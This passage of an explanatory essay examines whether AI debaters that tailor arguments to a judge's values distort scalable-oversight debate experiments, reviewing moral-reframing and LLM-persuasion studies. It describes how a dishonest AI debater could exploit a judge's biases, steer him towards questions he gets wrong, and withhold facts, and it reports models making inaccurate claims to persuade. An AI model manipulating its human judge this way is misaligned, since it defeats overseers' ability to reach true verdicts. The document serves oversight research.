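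Model judges are much cheaper, but asking the same one again adds little information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports how strongly errors were correlated when a single model voted repeatedly on the same items. On one benchmark, the correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.7, eight votes carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, so the experimenter needs more questions and more varied judges.

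A model that stands in for Carl may also misrepresent him, which does the most damage if it happens more in one arm than in the other. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes this point about companies that use model judges to test product changes. The judge's errors only shrink or stretch the measured effect if it is equally accurate in both arms, but they can change the effect's sign if its accuracy differs between them.

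Suppose that people's accuracy falls from 57.4 percent in plain debates to 50.0 percent when both sides tailor their arguments. In the plain debates, the model disagrees with the human verdict 10 percent of the time, whether that verdict is right or wrong, and so scores 56.0 percent. In the tailored debates, it gives the right verdict in a fifth of the cases where flattery misleads people, and the wrong verdict in a twentieth of the cases people get right. It then scores 57.5 percent. From the model's scores, the experimenter would conclude that tailoring slightly helps the truthful side, although it lowered the human judges' accuracy by more than 7 points.

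### Errors that favour neither side and errors that favour one

Carl's loyalty to his party makes him predictable, but not always wrong. A judge's error is truth-independent if it pulls towards the truth as often as away from it. If half the questions are clash cases, a judge with k = 0.5 is right 57 percent of the time on those and 79 percent on the rest. The average is 68 percent, one point below a neutral judge. Pandering to such a judge would help honest and dishonest debaters equally often.

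An experimenter can design a study so that judges' errors don't depend on which side has the true answer. In the study by Liu and colleagues, judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. The researchers balanced the speaking order, so this large bias didn't favour the truth overall. If the honest debater had always spoken first, debate would have looked far better than it was.

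An error is truth-correlated if it favours one side overall. The choice of questions alone can cause this. If four in five questions are clash cases, accuracy falls to 62 percent with the same judge and debaters. The opposite mix would make the protocol look better by just as much. Experimenters should therefore report clash cases separately, and an average over a balanced set may be a poor guide to the questions people most need help with. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the ideal judge as neutral beforehand and unaware of which answer the untrusted model favours. The paper cautions that conditions may be less favourable in practice, for example when the question is whether an AI system is aligned.

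Tailoring can itself create a truth-correlated error. If gF is larger than gT, verdicts lean towards the falsehood even on a balanced set of questions. Debaters may also change which questions the judge has to answer. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers a judge who errs on at most a small fraction of questions, and asks which set of questions that fraction is measured on. Trained debaters might steer towards unusual questions, most of which the judge gets wrong. Carl may be reliable on nearly everything he hears in an ordinary week, but a debater who has learned his weak spots can move the argument from isotopes to federal rules about trucks. His everyday error rate would then be a poor guide to his error rate as a judge.

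### Why both sides would tailor even if the gains cancel

Kovařík and Carey treat debate as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose tailoring is worth 0.4 to each side in a clash case. If neither debater tailors, the judge picks the truth 57 percent of the time. This rises to 67 percent if only the honest debater tailors and falls to 48 percent if only the dishonest one does. Each debater therefore does better by tailoring, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to tailor, since neither can then gain by changing only its own choice. When both tailor, the judge picks the truth 57 percent of the time, the same as when neither does.

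With unequal gains of 0.6 and 0.3, the honest debater still tailors, because arguing plainly against a tailoring opponent would leave it with 43 percent instead of 50. A rule that kept both sides from learning anything about the judge would restore the honest debater's 57 percent, but the dishonest debater would lose by it. Because the game is zero-sum, no agreement to argue plainly can benefit both debaters, so whoever designs the debate has to impose any restraint.

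The honest debater will refrain from tailoring only if it would lose more by giving up evidence than it would gain from the appeal. If its net gain is −0.1 and the dishonest debater's is 0.4, it does best to keep to the isotope evidence and accept 48 percent, because tailoring would reduce that to 45. An experiment that made both sides tailor would then overstate the damage. A more realistic experiment would give both debaters the same description of the judge and let each decide whether to tailor.

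Even a very small gain makes tailoring worthwhile if it has no downside. So if researchers find trained debaters on both sides appealing to Carl's patriotism, they can infer that each side gains from it, but not which side gains more. To find that out, they would have to compare the verdicts with those from debates in which neither side knew who he was.

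## Whether arguments framed in the reader's own values persuade better

These calculations assume that tailoring persuades judges. Psychologists have tested this assumption most often for moral reframing. Almost all of their experiments are about politics. Participants read one short argument about a policy or candidate, see no rebuttal, and then report how much they support the policy or candidate.

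### Experiments on policies and candidates

In an experiment published in 2013, Feinberg and Willer had some participants read about how dirty and disgusting a polluted environment is, and others read about the devastation and danger that environmental damage causes. A control group read neither. Conservatives who read about dirt supported environmental laws more than conservatives in either of the other groups. They also believed in climate change more than conservatives who read about danger, according to Feinberg and Willer's later review.

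*From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015) then covered other issues and included liberals as well as conservatives. Four of the paper's six experiments tested persuasion. Participants read an article of about 260 to 350 words and rated their agreement with statements such as "I am in favor of universal health care" from 1 to 5. The table shows how much more support the reframed article won from its intended readers.

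| Position and intended readers | Reframed article | Comparison article | Participants | Extra support, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal health care, for conservatives | Purity: more uninsured people means more infected and unclean Americans | Fairness: health care is a basic right | 258 | 0.26 for universal health care, 0.38 for Obamacare |
| High military spending, for liberals | Fairness: the military lets disadvantaged people overcome poverty | Loyalty and authority: the military unites the nation and keeps it the greatest | 306 | 0.52 |
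| Same-sex marriage, for conservatives | Loyalty: gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans | Fairness: all citizens deserve equal treatment; or a history of skiing | 261 | 0.58 over fairness, 0.52 over skiing |
| English as the official language, for liberals | Fairness: immigrants who learn English face less discrimination | A history of neckties | 278 | 0.42 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 0.26 for universal health care, which falls just short.

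Conservatives who read the loyalty article supported same-sex marriage more than those who read the fairness article or the article about skiing, which was included as a baseline. Support was about the same in the fairness and skiing groups, so the loyalty article did not do better merely because the fairness article annoyed people. The estimate of its advantage over the skiing article is imprecise, though, with a 95 percent interval from 0.02 to 1.02 points.

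The intended readers were also less partisan than the labels suggest. Feinberg and Willer used a regression to estimate the effect for someone one standard deviation to the right or left of the average participant, rather than comparing averages for two camps, and their samples leaned liberal. On a scale where 1 is very liberal, 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative, the "conservative" was at 4.7 in the health-care experiment and 4.9 in the marriage experiment, while Carl is probably a 6.

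Voelkel and Feinberg (2018), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, used the technique to attack instead of defend. Ten weeks before the 2016 American election, they showed 397 people a short message against Donald Trump. One version, about loyalty, accused him of disloyalty and of dodging the Vietnam War draft. The other, about fairness, accused him of discriminating against Muslims. Participants then rated how likely they were to vote for him, from 0 to 100. Conservatives averaged 56 after the loyalty message and 75 after the fairness message. Ratings from moderates and liberals differed little between the two versions.

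A parallel experiment about Hillary Clinton, with 392 people, gave weaker results. Liberals put their chance of voting for her at 63 after reading an attack on her fairness that cited her paid speeches to Wall Street banks, and at 76 after reading an attack on her loyalty that cited the deaths in Benghazi. But liberals in both groups were equally willing to accept her as president. Voelkel and Feinberg found no statistically significant evidence on any of the three measures that the message's effect depended on the reader's ideology.

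Even the 19-point gap in the Trump result is uncertain. Only 85 of the participants were conservatives, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 32 points. There was no control group, so it is also unclear whether the loyalty message lowered support for Trump or the fairness message raised it. The two messages also differed in their facts as well as their values. Some conservatives may not have known about the draft, and might have objected to it however the message was worded. This makes the result weaker evidence for the theory, but it hardly matters to a debater, who can choose both the facts and the values.

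### Why a matching argument might persuade

Feinberg and Willer argue that these arguments persuade because readers come to see the position as agreeing with their own values. In the military experiment, they asked participants whether the armed forces help to reduce inequality in the United States. Liberals who had read the fairness article agreed 0.63 points more, and this difference statistically accounted for part of their greater support for military spending. Once the analysis included readers' views on fairness, their ratings of the article's originality explained nothing further. In the marriage experiment, conservatives said that the loyalty article resonated with their values 0.48 points more than the fairness article did, and this difference again accounted for part of the effect.

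The experiment on official English comes closer to testing the explanation, because Feinberg and Willer measured each participant's values instead of inferring them from politics. After reading the fairness article, people who ranked fairness well above other values moved 0.48 points towards supporting English as the official language, while people who cared less about fairness did not move significantly.

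The evidence that these arguments persuade by resonating with readers' values is weaker than it looks. Feinberg and Willer randomly assigned the articles, but not how well they fitted each reader's values. They asked about fit after people had read the article, and a reader persuaded for another reason may well say that it fitted. Their review also mentions rival explanations. Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty found that conservatives thought environmental messages were clearer and easier to relate to when written in their own moral terms. Wolsko, Ariceaga and Seiden found that such messages worked largely because readers took the writer for a fellow conservative.

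If Wolsko and colleagues are right, much of what looks like an appeal to values is really an appeal to identity, and its effect should depend on who is speaking. Feinberg and Willer expect that liberals would reject even a well-framed case for military spending if it came from a conservative broadcaster they despised. Later work by Voelkel and Willer provides some evidence against this, because conservatives gave more support to a fictional Democratic candidate when he justified progressive economic policies by patriotism and respect for tradition. But Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, point out that participants also read about the candidate's principles, which matched the values in his appeal, so they had reason to think him sincere. A debater whose side is decided by a coin toss can't offer a judge that evidence of sincerity.

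### Larger tests and smaller effects

The early experiments were small, so they could reliably detect only large effects. In the health-care experiment, a difference in support for Obamacare had to exceed about 0.35 points, or 9 percent of the scale's range, to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.12 points, an experiment of that size would produce a significant result about one time in ten, and that result would overstate the difference roughly threefold or more.

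Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla list five papers that did not find moral reframing effective, or found it only partly effective. One is by Martin Day and colleagues, whose 2014 experiments found that appeals to conservative values moved conservatives but appeals to liberal values didn't move liberals. The list also includes papers by Peterson and Simonovits, by Luttrell and Trentadue, and by van de Rijt, Akin, Willer and Feinberg (2016). In their review, Feinberg and Willer suggest that messages fail when they connect the policy to the value too weakly or bury the connection among other arguments. This is plausible for Day and colleagues, whose messages were a single sentence long, but the same explanation could easily be given for any message after it has failed.

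That excuse is harder to make for a preregistered replication, because the researchers commit to their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data. Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, wrote separate environmental messages about loyalty, authority and purity. They first confirmed with 96 Americans that each message conveyed its intended value. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla also count this paper among the five.

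*Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports in an endnote what may be the hardest result for the theory to explain. The researchers asked 2,151 Americans for their opinions of crime-surveillance technology and the moral concerns behind them. A week later, the participants read either a neutral description of the technology or an argument against it based on harm, liberty or cost. The researchers had predicted that people who cared about harm would respond to the harm argument, and people who cared about liberty to the liberty argument, but they found no such effect. All three arguments lowered support by between 0.42 and 0.44 standard deviations. Harm and liberty may be too alike for a fair test, since few Americans are indifferent to either, but the sample was several times larger than any in the 2015 paper.

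Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), a group that again includes Feinberg, have since run a much larger test of climate messages in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. They tried the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, compared with differences of 6 to 15 percent of the scale in the 2015 experiments. None of the ten raised donations to environmental causes, but this matters less for judging, since a verdict costs the judge no money.

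According to a summary by the science-communication project ScienceUpFirst, the most successful messages told readers that scientists agree and warned them about fake debates meant to hide the agreement. A message about keeping American land pure also did well. But Voelkel and colleagues found that the messages' effects varied little between the parties, as one would expect from Coppock's work on parallel persuasion. The purity message's success therefore doesn't show that tailoring a message to its readers' values, as moral reframing does, makes it more persuasive.

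*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of getting people to speak up, campaign or give money for climate action, on 31,324 Americans. An appeal to purity and sanctity was among the most effective, and it worked on Republicans too, so it can reach people who usually resist the cause. But the same caution applies to this more favourable result, because to show a gain from tailoring, the appeal would have to beat the best general message among Republicans. The most consistently effective message was a different one, about how much people can achieve together and how good it feels.

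A debater could also be wrong about what the reader values. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, ran three climate experiments with 3,455 people in all. They identified each person's most important moral value rather than assuming that conservatives care most about purity. For most conservatives, as for most liberals, it was care and compassion. Messages that matched that value modestly increased climate concern and support for climate policies across the political spectrum, but messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

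In Carl's case, this is a reason not to infer his values from his party. If he cares most about people's suffering, the honest debater's tailored argument, which appealed to loyalty and purity, might have done worse than the plain one. The finding is hard to reconcile with the 2013 experiment, in which conservatives responded better to purity than to harm. One possible explanation is that conservatives associate the usual warnings about environmental harm with the other party, however much they care about harm itself. A debater needs good information about the judge's values for a value appeal to be worthwhile. If a wrong guess weakens the argument as much as a right guess strengthens it, the debater has to guess right more than half the time for tailoring to help on average.

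*Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, by Kalla, Levine and Broockman, describes a preregistered field experiment with 1,034 voters in northern New England. In conversations about abortion, 52 Planned Parenthood canvassers listened for the moral values in what each person said, then made their case in terms of those values. The conversations greatly increased people's interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed views on policy. An earlier study of long doorstep conversations had found no effect on attitudes to abortion.

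This is the best evidence that personal tailoring works outside a survey, but the evidence that tailoring caused the effect comes from a comparison with an earlier study, which may have differed in other ways. The method also requires a conversation. A canvasser can ask a voter what matters to her, but a debater in most experiments addresses a judge who says little until the verdict. The debater would have to rely on a description of the judge, which may be no better than a guess based on party membership.

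Research on matching in general is more encouraging than the climate megastudies. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) combined 5,251 effect sizes from 702 experiments that matched messages to people's goals, needs or values. The average correlation between matching and persuasion was 0.20, so matching accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in how people responded. Most kinds of matching in that average have nothing to do with morality, so it isn't a measure of how well moral reframing works, but it makes a true effect of zero unlikely. The most reasonable estimate is a small gain when the speaker judges the reader's values correctly, and possibly a loss when the speaker misjudges them.

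### Persuaded but less willing to bend

A moral argument can also make readers see their opinion as more of a moral matter. After their experiment on surveillance, Kodapanakkal and colleagues ran two more, with 1,590 and 1,015 participants, on algorithms that companies use to choose whom to hire. Some participants read a moral argument that the algorithms were biased and harmful, and others read a practical argument that they were expensive and inefficient. Both arguments turned people against the algorithms to a similar degree, but people who read the moral one became more likely to say that their view was a matter of fundamental right and wrong. Across the three experiments, this moral conviction rose by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations after moral arguments and fell by 0.10 to 0.20 after practical ones.

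In the last experiment, Kodapanakkal and colleagues also measured willingness to compromise. Participants chose among six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and were told they would earn money only if a partner with the opposite view chose the same policy. Those who had read the moral argument conceded 0.16 standard deviations less than the control group. They also liked a mayoral candidate who agreed with them and refused to negotiate more than the control group did. The effects on compromise were small, and some other measures showed no effect.

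The change in conviction matters more for judging than any effect on compromise, because a judge who has to pick one of two answers can't compromise. People tend to regard their moral convictions as facts, and other research finds that they are hard to persuade about views they hold this way. If a debater's opening appeal turns Carl's opinion of climate science into a matter of right and wrong, later evidence may count for less. That would hurt whichever debater depends more on evidence, which is usually the honest one. Kodapanakkal and colleagues gave each participant only one argument, so they couldn't see whether this happens.

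In the hiring-algorithm study, the practical arguments persuaded about as well as the moral ones and left people less morally invested, which is also a reason for an honest debater to argue plainly. If Carl already treats the question as a test of loyalty, the debater might do better to talk about isotopes than to appeal to a rival loyalty. But hiring algorithms are not a partisan issue in the way that climate change is, and calming someone down may be harder when his party has a position.

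### Why people seldom argue this way

Few people reframe their arguments unless somebody suggests it. In the other two experiments of the 2015 paper, Feinberg and Willer asked participants to write the arguments themselves. They asked 93 liberals to persuade conservatives who opposed same-sex marriage, and offered those who succeeded a chance at a $50 bonus. Only 9 percent appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, while 74 percent appealed to care or fairness. About a third contradicted conservative values, for instance by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the law. Of the 84 conservatives who tried to persuade liberals that English should be the official language, 8 percent appealed to values that liberals emphasize.

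People can recognize a reframed argument more easily than they can think of one. Feinberg and Willer showed other participants the two articles on same-sex marriage or on military spending and asked which would persuade the other side better. Among liberals, 64 percent chose the reframed article, as did 85 percent of conservatives. Of those who chose it, 20 percent of the liberals and 6 percent of the conservatives said they still wouldn't use it.

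Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla studied that refusal. They asked 249 American liberals to imagine running a workshop on the environment for a conservative audience, and to open it with either a liberal message about care or a conservative one about loyalty, authority and purity. Of the participants, 73 percent chose the conservative message, mostly because they thought it would work. Those who chose the liberal message were more likely to say they wanted to be true to their own beliefs. One of them conceded that the conservative message might do better in some places but found it "too disingenuous".

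Some people who chose the conservative message also had mild qualms. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated feelings such as dishonesty or disgust with themselves at 1.28 for the message they had chosen and 1.16 for the one they had rejected. A few showed open contempt for the audience and chose the message because they thought conservatives had no compassion to appeal to. Several people refused the patriotic message because they thought it sounded pushy and would put conservatives off, not as a matter of integrity. The choice was also hypothetical, and saying such things to a room of neighbours may be harder.

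People rarely reframe arguments, seemingly more because it doesn't occur to them than because they object to it. They can also learn to do it. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) found that students who had completed a programme about moral differences reframed messages more accurately than students still waiting to take it. A debate between people who haven't practised moral reframing may therefore contain very little of it.

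### From supporting a policy to judging a fact

Most of these experiments measured what people want. The military spending article that appealed to fairness gave liberals a reason relevant to their decision, but Carl's values aren't evidence of what caused the warming. Framing that changes support for a policy may therefore have less effect, or none, when the question has a correct answer.

The 2013 experiment is the main sign that it might not disappear. Conservatives who read about dirt and contamination believed more strongly in climate change, although disgust at pollution is no evidence about the climate. People may accept a fact more easily once its implications seem less foreign to them. Their belief moved towards the truth only because the experimenters were arguing for something true. The experiment didn't test an equally disgusting article that defended a falsehood, so it can't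 show whether the same appeal would have worked as well for the other side.

An honest debater also needs Carl to trust the people who collected the evidence, and value appeals may not help with that. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, the plan for a large experiment, cites a 2025 study by Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens. They tested messages tailored to American conservatives and found no change in the readers' trust in scientists.

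Kodapanakkal and colleagues planned their samples around an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, based on work by Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer on progressive candidates. That figure gives a rough idea of what a small attitude effect could do to verdicts. The standard conversion makes it about 0.33 in log-odds, which would raise Carl's chance of choosing the true answer from 35 percent to 43. This assumes that value appeals move verdicts on facts as much as they move support for candidates, and that nobody replies. Both assumptions are generous, and the climate megastudy suggests that 0.18 may also be too high.

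In the experiments, appeals to readers' values raised support for positions the readers tended to oppose but did little for positions they already held, which hints that the honest debater would gain more in a clash case. Conservatives supported military spending equally whether the article was about loyalty or fairness. Neither article on same-sex marriage raised liberals' support significantly above that of people who read about skiing. Feinberg and Willer suspect, however, that liberals' support had no room to rise because it already averaged 4.54 out of 5. Carl, by contrast, gives the false answer a probability of only 65 percent, which leaves a dishonest debater plenty of room to raise it.

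## Whether language models persuade better when they know the reader

A campaign that wants to appeal to each voter's values needs someone to write each appeal. A language model can write a different one for every reader at almost no cost, so models might get more out of tailoring than the human writers in the reframing experiments did. The best-known evidence for this partly depended on a calculation error, which its authors corrected in September 2026.

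### GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people to debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They then argued a randomly assigned side in writing for about ten minutes, against either another participant or a 2023 version of GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received these six facts, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use them to make its arguments more persuasive. The researchers also divided the questions into three groups by how strongly people felt about them, which made 12 conditions of 50 debates each.

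Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Salvi and colleagues compared the odds that a participant would end up closer to the opponent's side, adjusting for the participant's initial rating. When GPT-4 had the six facts, those odds were 81.2 percent higher (95 percent interval, 26.0 to 160.7 percent) than with a human opponent who had no such information. In a simpler analysis, the difference was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

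The researchers also expressed the result as 64.4 percent, which many people have misread. Gizmodo, for example, reported that the AI was 64.4 percent more persuasive than human opponents. The figure measures how often GPT-4 was more persuasive, not how much more persuasive it was. Odds that are 1.812 times as high convert to 1.812/2.812, or 0.644. If many debates against GPT-4 were each paired with a debate against a person, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 64.4 percent of the pairs, excluding ties, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Ties are likely on a five-point scale. If 40 percent of the pairs were ties, GPT-4 would be ahead in 39 percent of all pairs and the person in 21 percent.

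Neither figure isolates the effect of tailoring, because GPT-4 differs from a human opponent in much more than its access to six facts. Without the facts, GPT-4 still raised the odds by 21.9 percent relative to human opponents, though this was not statistically significant. Measuring what the facts contributed requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original article reported a significant difference between the two (p = 0.04), but in *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues reran the analysis and found that it was not significant. The facts raised the odds by 48.7 percent (interval −2.9 to 127.6 percent, p = 0.07). They now advise caution about attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalization alone.

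Only GPT-4 with the facts was significantly better than people, but this doesn't show that the two versions of GPT-4 differed from each other. It is easy to mistakenly infer that they did, even without a calculation error. In log-odds, the corrected estimate is a gain of 0.40, about what the earlier worked examples assumed for a debater who tailors. The data are also compatible with no gain, or with a gain of 0.82.

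There are other reasons for doubt. People who received the six facts did slightly worse than people who didn't, though not significantly. They had only a few minutes to write each argument, which may have been too little to use the facts. GPT-4's writing was also similar with and without the facts on measures such as length, tone and analytical language. If it used them well, it must have done so through its choice of arguments, which these measures would largely miss.

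Unlike judges, the participants were also defending a side, and many became more convinced of it. An earlier working paper by Salvi and colleagues, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported results from the first 820 participants. Those who debated another person moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's position, while those who debated GPT-4 with the facts moved 0.14 points towards it. The researchers suspected that people were persuading themselves by writing out their own arguments first, which Carl would not do because he only listens.

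According to the working paper, the researchers wanted questions that anybody could argue about without looking things up, so they rejected "Is Human Activity Primarily Responsible for Global Climate Change?" because it called for data and research. This is almost exactly the question that Carl has to decide. The experiment therefore excluded the kind of dispute in which one debater has most of the evidence.

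Other researchers have relied on the 81.2 percent as if it measured personalization. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used it to estimate an expected effect of 0.33 standard deviations, and so how many participants they needed. They showed 835 people texts on ten of the questions that had changed participants' minds most in the earlier study. The texts GPT-4 tailored to each reader's profile moved readers no more than neutral texts did. A small model did better by 0.30 standard deviations once the researchers had trained it on persuasive arguments. The results show that a profile isn't enough to make a model's writing persuasive, but they can't show how much the profiles helped, because every persuasive text was personalized.

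*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found no clear difference between models and people, with models more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.09). This doesn't settle whether models persuade better when they know the reader, because it too compares models with people, and only one of the seven studies, by Salvi and colleagues, gave a model any information about its readers.

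### Generic arguments are hard to beat

An experiment on tailoring needs a comparison group that receives untailored answers from the same model. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of trust in chatbots, describes a research team that added such a group only in its fourth experiment. In the first three, chatbots fitted their answers to each participant's political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. The benefit disappeared in the fourth experiment, when the comparison group was included.

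In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute compared political messages that GPT-4 wrote for readers with particular attributes with messages it wrote for no particular reader. Both kinds persuaded people, but the targeted messages did no better, even when the researchers varied how many attributes GPT-4 received and which ones.

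Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may depend on the policy and not on the audience, which is close to Coppock's view. Alternatively, GPT-4 may predict poorly what people in narrow demographic groups believe, in which case a better model could make better use of the same information. When the psychologists Teeny and Matz objected that the result did not prove AI personalization useless, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and said the finding might be a lower bound.

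A far larger trial has since found a gain, but a very small one. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

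The researchers tried three kinds of personalization. The simplest put each person's initial rating, and their written reasons for it, into the model's instructions. The second trained models on earlier conversations, along with this information and nine demographic and political facts about each person. In the third, another model used the same information to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at every turn.

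Across all three, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64). Models without it moved people by 8.5 points, so information about the person made them about 5 percent more persuasive. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments, and other changes made much more difference. Still, the interval excludes zero, so *Personalized to Persuade* goes too far in describing personalization as ineffective in this trial.

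| Change to the model or its instructions | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Information about the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply, for two open Llama models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of the same size | 3.50 |

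The last two changes are forms of post-training, which is whatever developers do to a model after its initial training on text. Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing the instructions made them up to 27 percent more so.

A gain of 0.43 points would be almost impossible to detect in a debate experiment. If the accuracy of verdicts changed by the same amount, and accuracy was close to 50 percent, an experimenter would need about 212,000 verdicts in each arm to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The change in accuracy could differ from the change in opinion, since a nearly undecided judge may change a verdict after a very small change of opinion. Still, with an effect this small, it is unsurprising that experiments with a few hundred people disagree about whether personalization works.

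Each model received one of eight strategies at random, and the instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. Instructions to use moral reframing worked less well than simply asking the model to be as persuasive as possible. This is weak evidence against moral reframing itself, because the models were given at most people's opinions, demographics and politics, not their measured moral values, and may have done the reframing badly.

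But it fits the worry that appeals to values replace evidence. Strategies that led models to make more factual claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. If that relationship is causal, knowing the person increased persuasion about as much as one and a half extra claims would. A debater limited to 100 words a turn might persuade more by adding another fact about carbon dioxide than by mentioning Carl's years in the Army.

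Those extra claims were often less reliable. The researchers had a model check 466,769 of them, after confirming that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, accuracy was 62 percent when it was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Its claims were also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older version's. The Llama models' accuracy fell by 2.2 points when a second model chose the replies.

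The researchers estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings at 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average condition.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. In one arm of the experiment, the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, and it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims also weren't more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes probably runs out of good ones. In these conversations, though, only the person the model was trying to persuade could object.

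### Information that bears on the decision

The most favourable results for tailoring come from messages that fit people's personalities or values. Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 people, on subjects that included exercise, environmental protection and charitable giving. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, the messages that ChatGPT had personalized influenced people significantly more than the others. Simchon and colleagues, cited by Salvi and colleagues, had ChatGPT rewrite political advertisements to suit readers' personality traits, and the rewritten versions were slightly more persuasive than generic ones. *Personalized to Persuade* concludes that models should use personality traits or moral foundations instead of demographics.

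This is plausible, since a guess about someone's values can be wrong and can backfire, as in the climate experiments of Reinero and colleagues. But the studies also measured different things. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) lists the work of Matz and colleagues among studies in which people rated personalized content as more persuasive. People can admire a message that was plainly written for them without changing their minds, so tailoring that raises ratings may not change verdicts.

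Knowing what someone knows and wants in a particular case may be more useful than knowing their demographics or personality. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game about choosing between three policies. The persuader knew exactly how each policy would affect, say, the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target, the person or program making the choice, knew only part of this. The researchers set up the game so that the target would start out preferring one policy, would prefer a second if it learned everything, and would choose the persuader's policy only if it learned certain facts and not others. The persuader therefore had to tailor its argument by choosing which facts to reveal, as the dishonest debater did when telling Carl about the record highs of 1936.

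In one version, the target was a program that changed its choice only if new facts made another policy better by its assigned values. OpenAI's o3 won 65 percent of these games when it could see what the target knew and valued, but 6 percent when it had to find out by asking. Human persuaders won 22 percent when they could see this information and 29 percent when they had to ask, so seeing it did not help them.

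In the most realistic version, the targets chose according to their own preferences, and o3 won 43 percent of the games without the information and 94 percent with it. This is by far the largest apparent gain that any of these trials found with human readers, but it is also one of the least secure, with only 23 games played without the information and 18 with it. The researchers had discarded more than half of the games they collected in this version, mostly because people's first choices didn't match the preferences they had given in a survey. When the researchers relaxed that rule, the difference was no longer significant. In another version, people played the part of someone with assigned values, and o3 won 51 percent without the information and 66 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

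The result against the program is much more solid, and it explains why a profile and a list of someone's doubts might have such different effects. The game gave o3 information about which facts would change the target's decision. A debater can't get that from Carl's voting record, and would learn more from hearing that he thinks volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide than people do, or that he distrusts readings from city weather stations. The game also favours tailoring more than Carl's question does, because the game is about choosing a policy rather than a matter of fact.

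### The cost of a wrong profile

Caffier and colleagues tested the effect of posts tailored to a different kind of reader. Participants read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Each participant saw two generic posts, two written for people like them in age, sex, politics and religiosity, and two written for roughly the opposite kind of person. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might see a post written for a young, left-wing woman with no religion.

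The first experiment, with 658 participants, found a penalty for misfitting posts but no gain from fitting ones. The second, with 642, found the reverse. Posts that fitted the reader received 13.7 percent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts and 11.0 percent for misfitting ones. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so the change must have come from the new human writers, the new readers or chance. In the second experiment the human writers addressed people like themselves, whom they may have understood better.

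Participants also rated the posts' persuasiveness on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's generic posts averaged 4.94, its fitting posts 4.93 and its misfitting posts 4.55. The differences were small and not significant for human-written posts. GPT-4.5 may have followed its instructions about the reader more obviously than people did, which would make a mismatch easier to notice.

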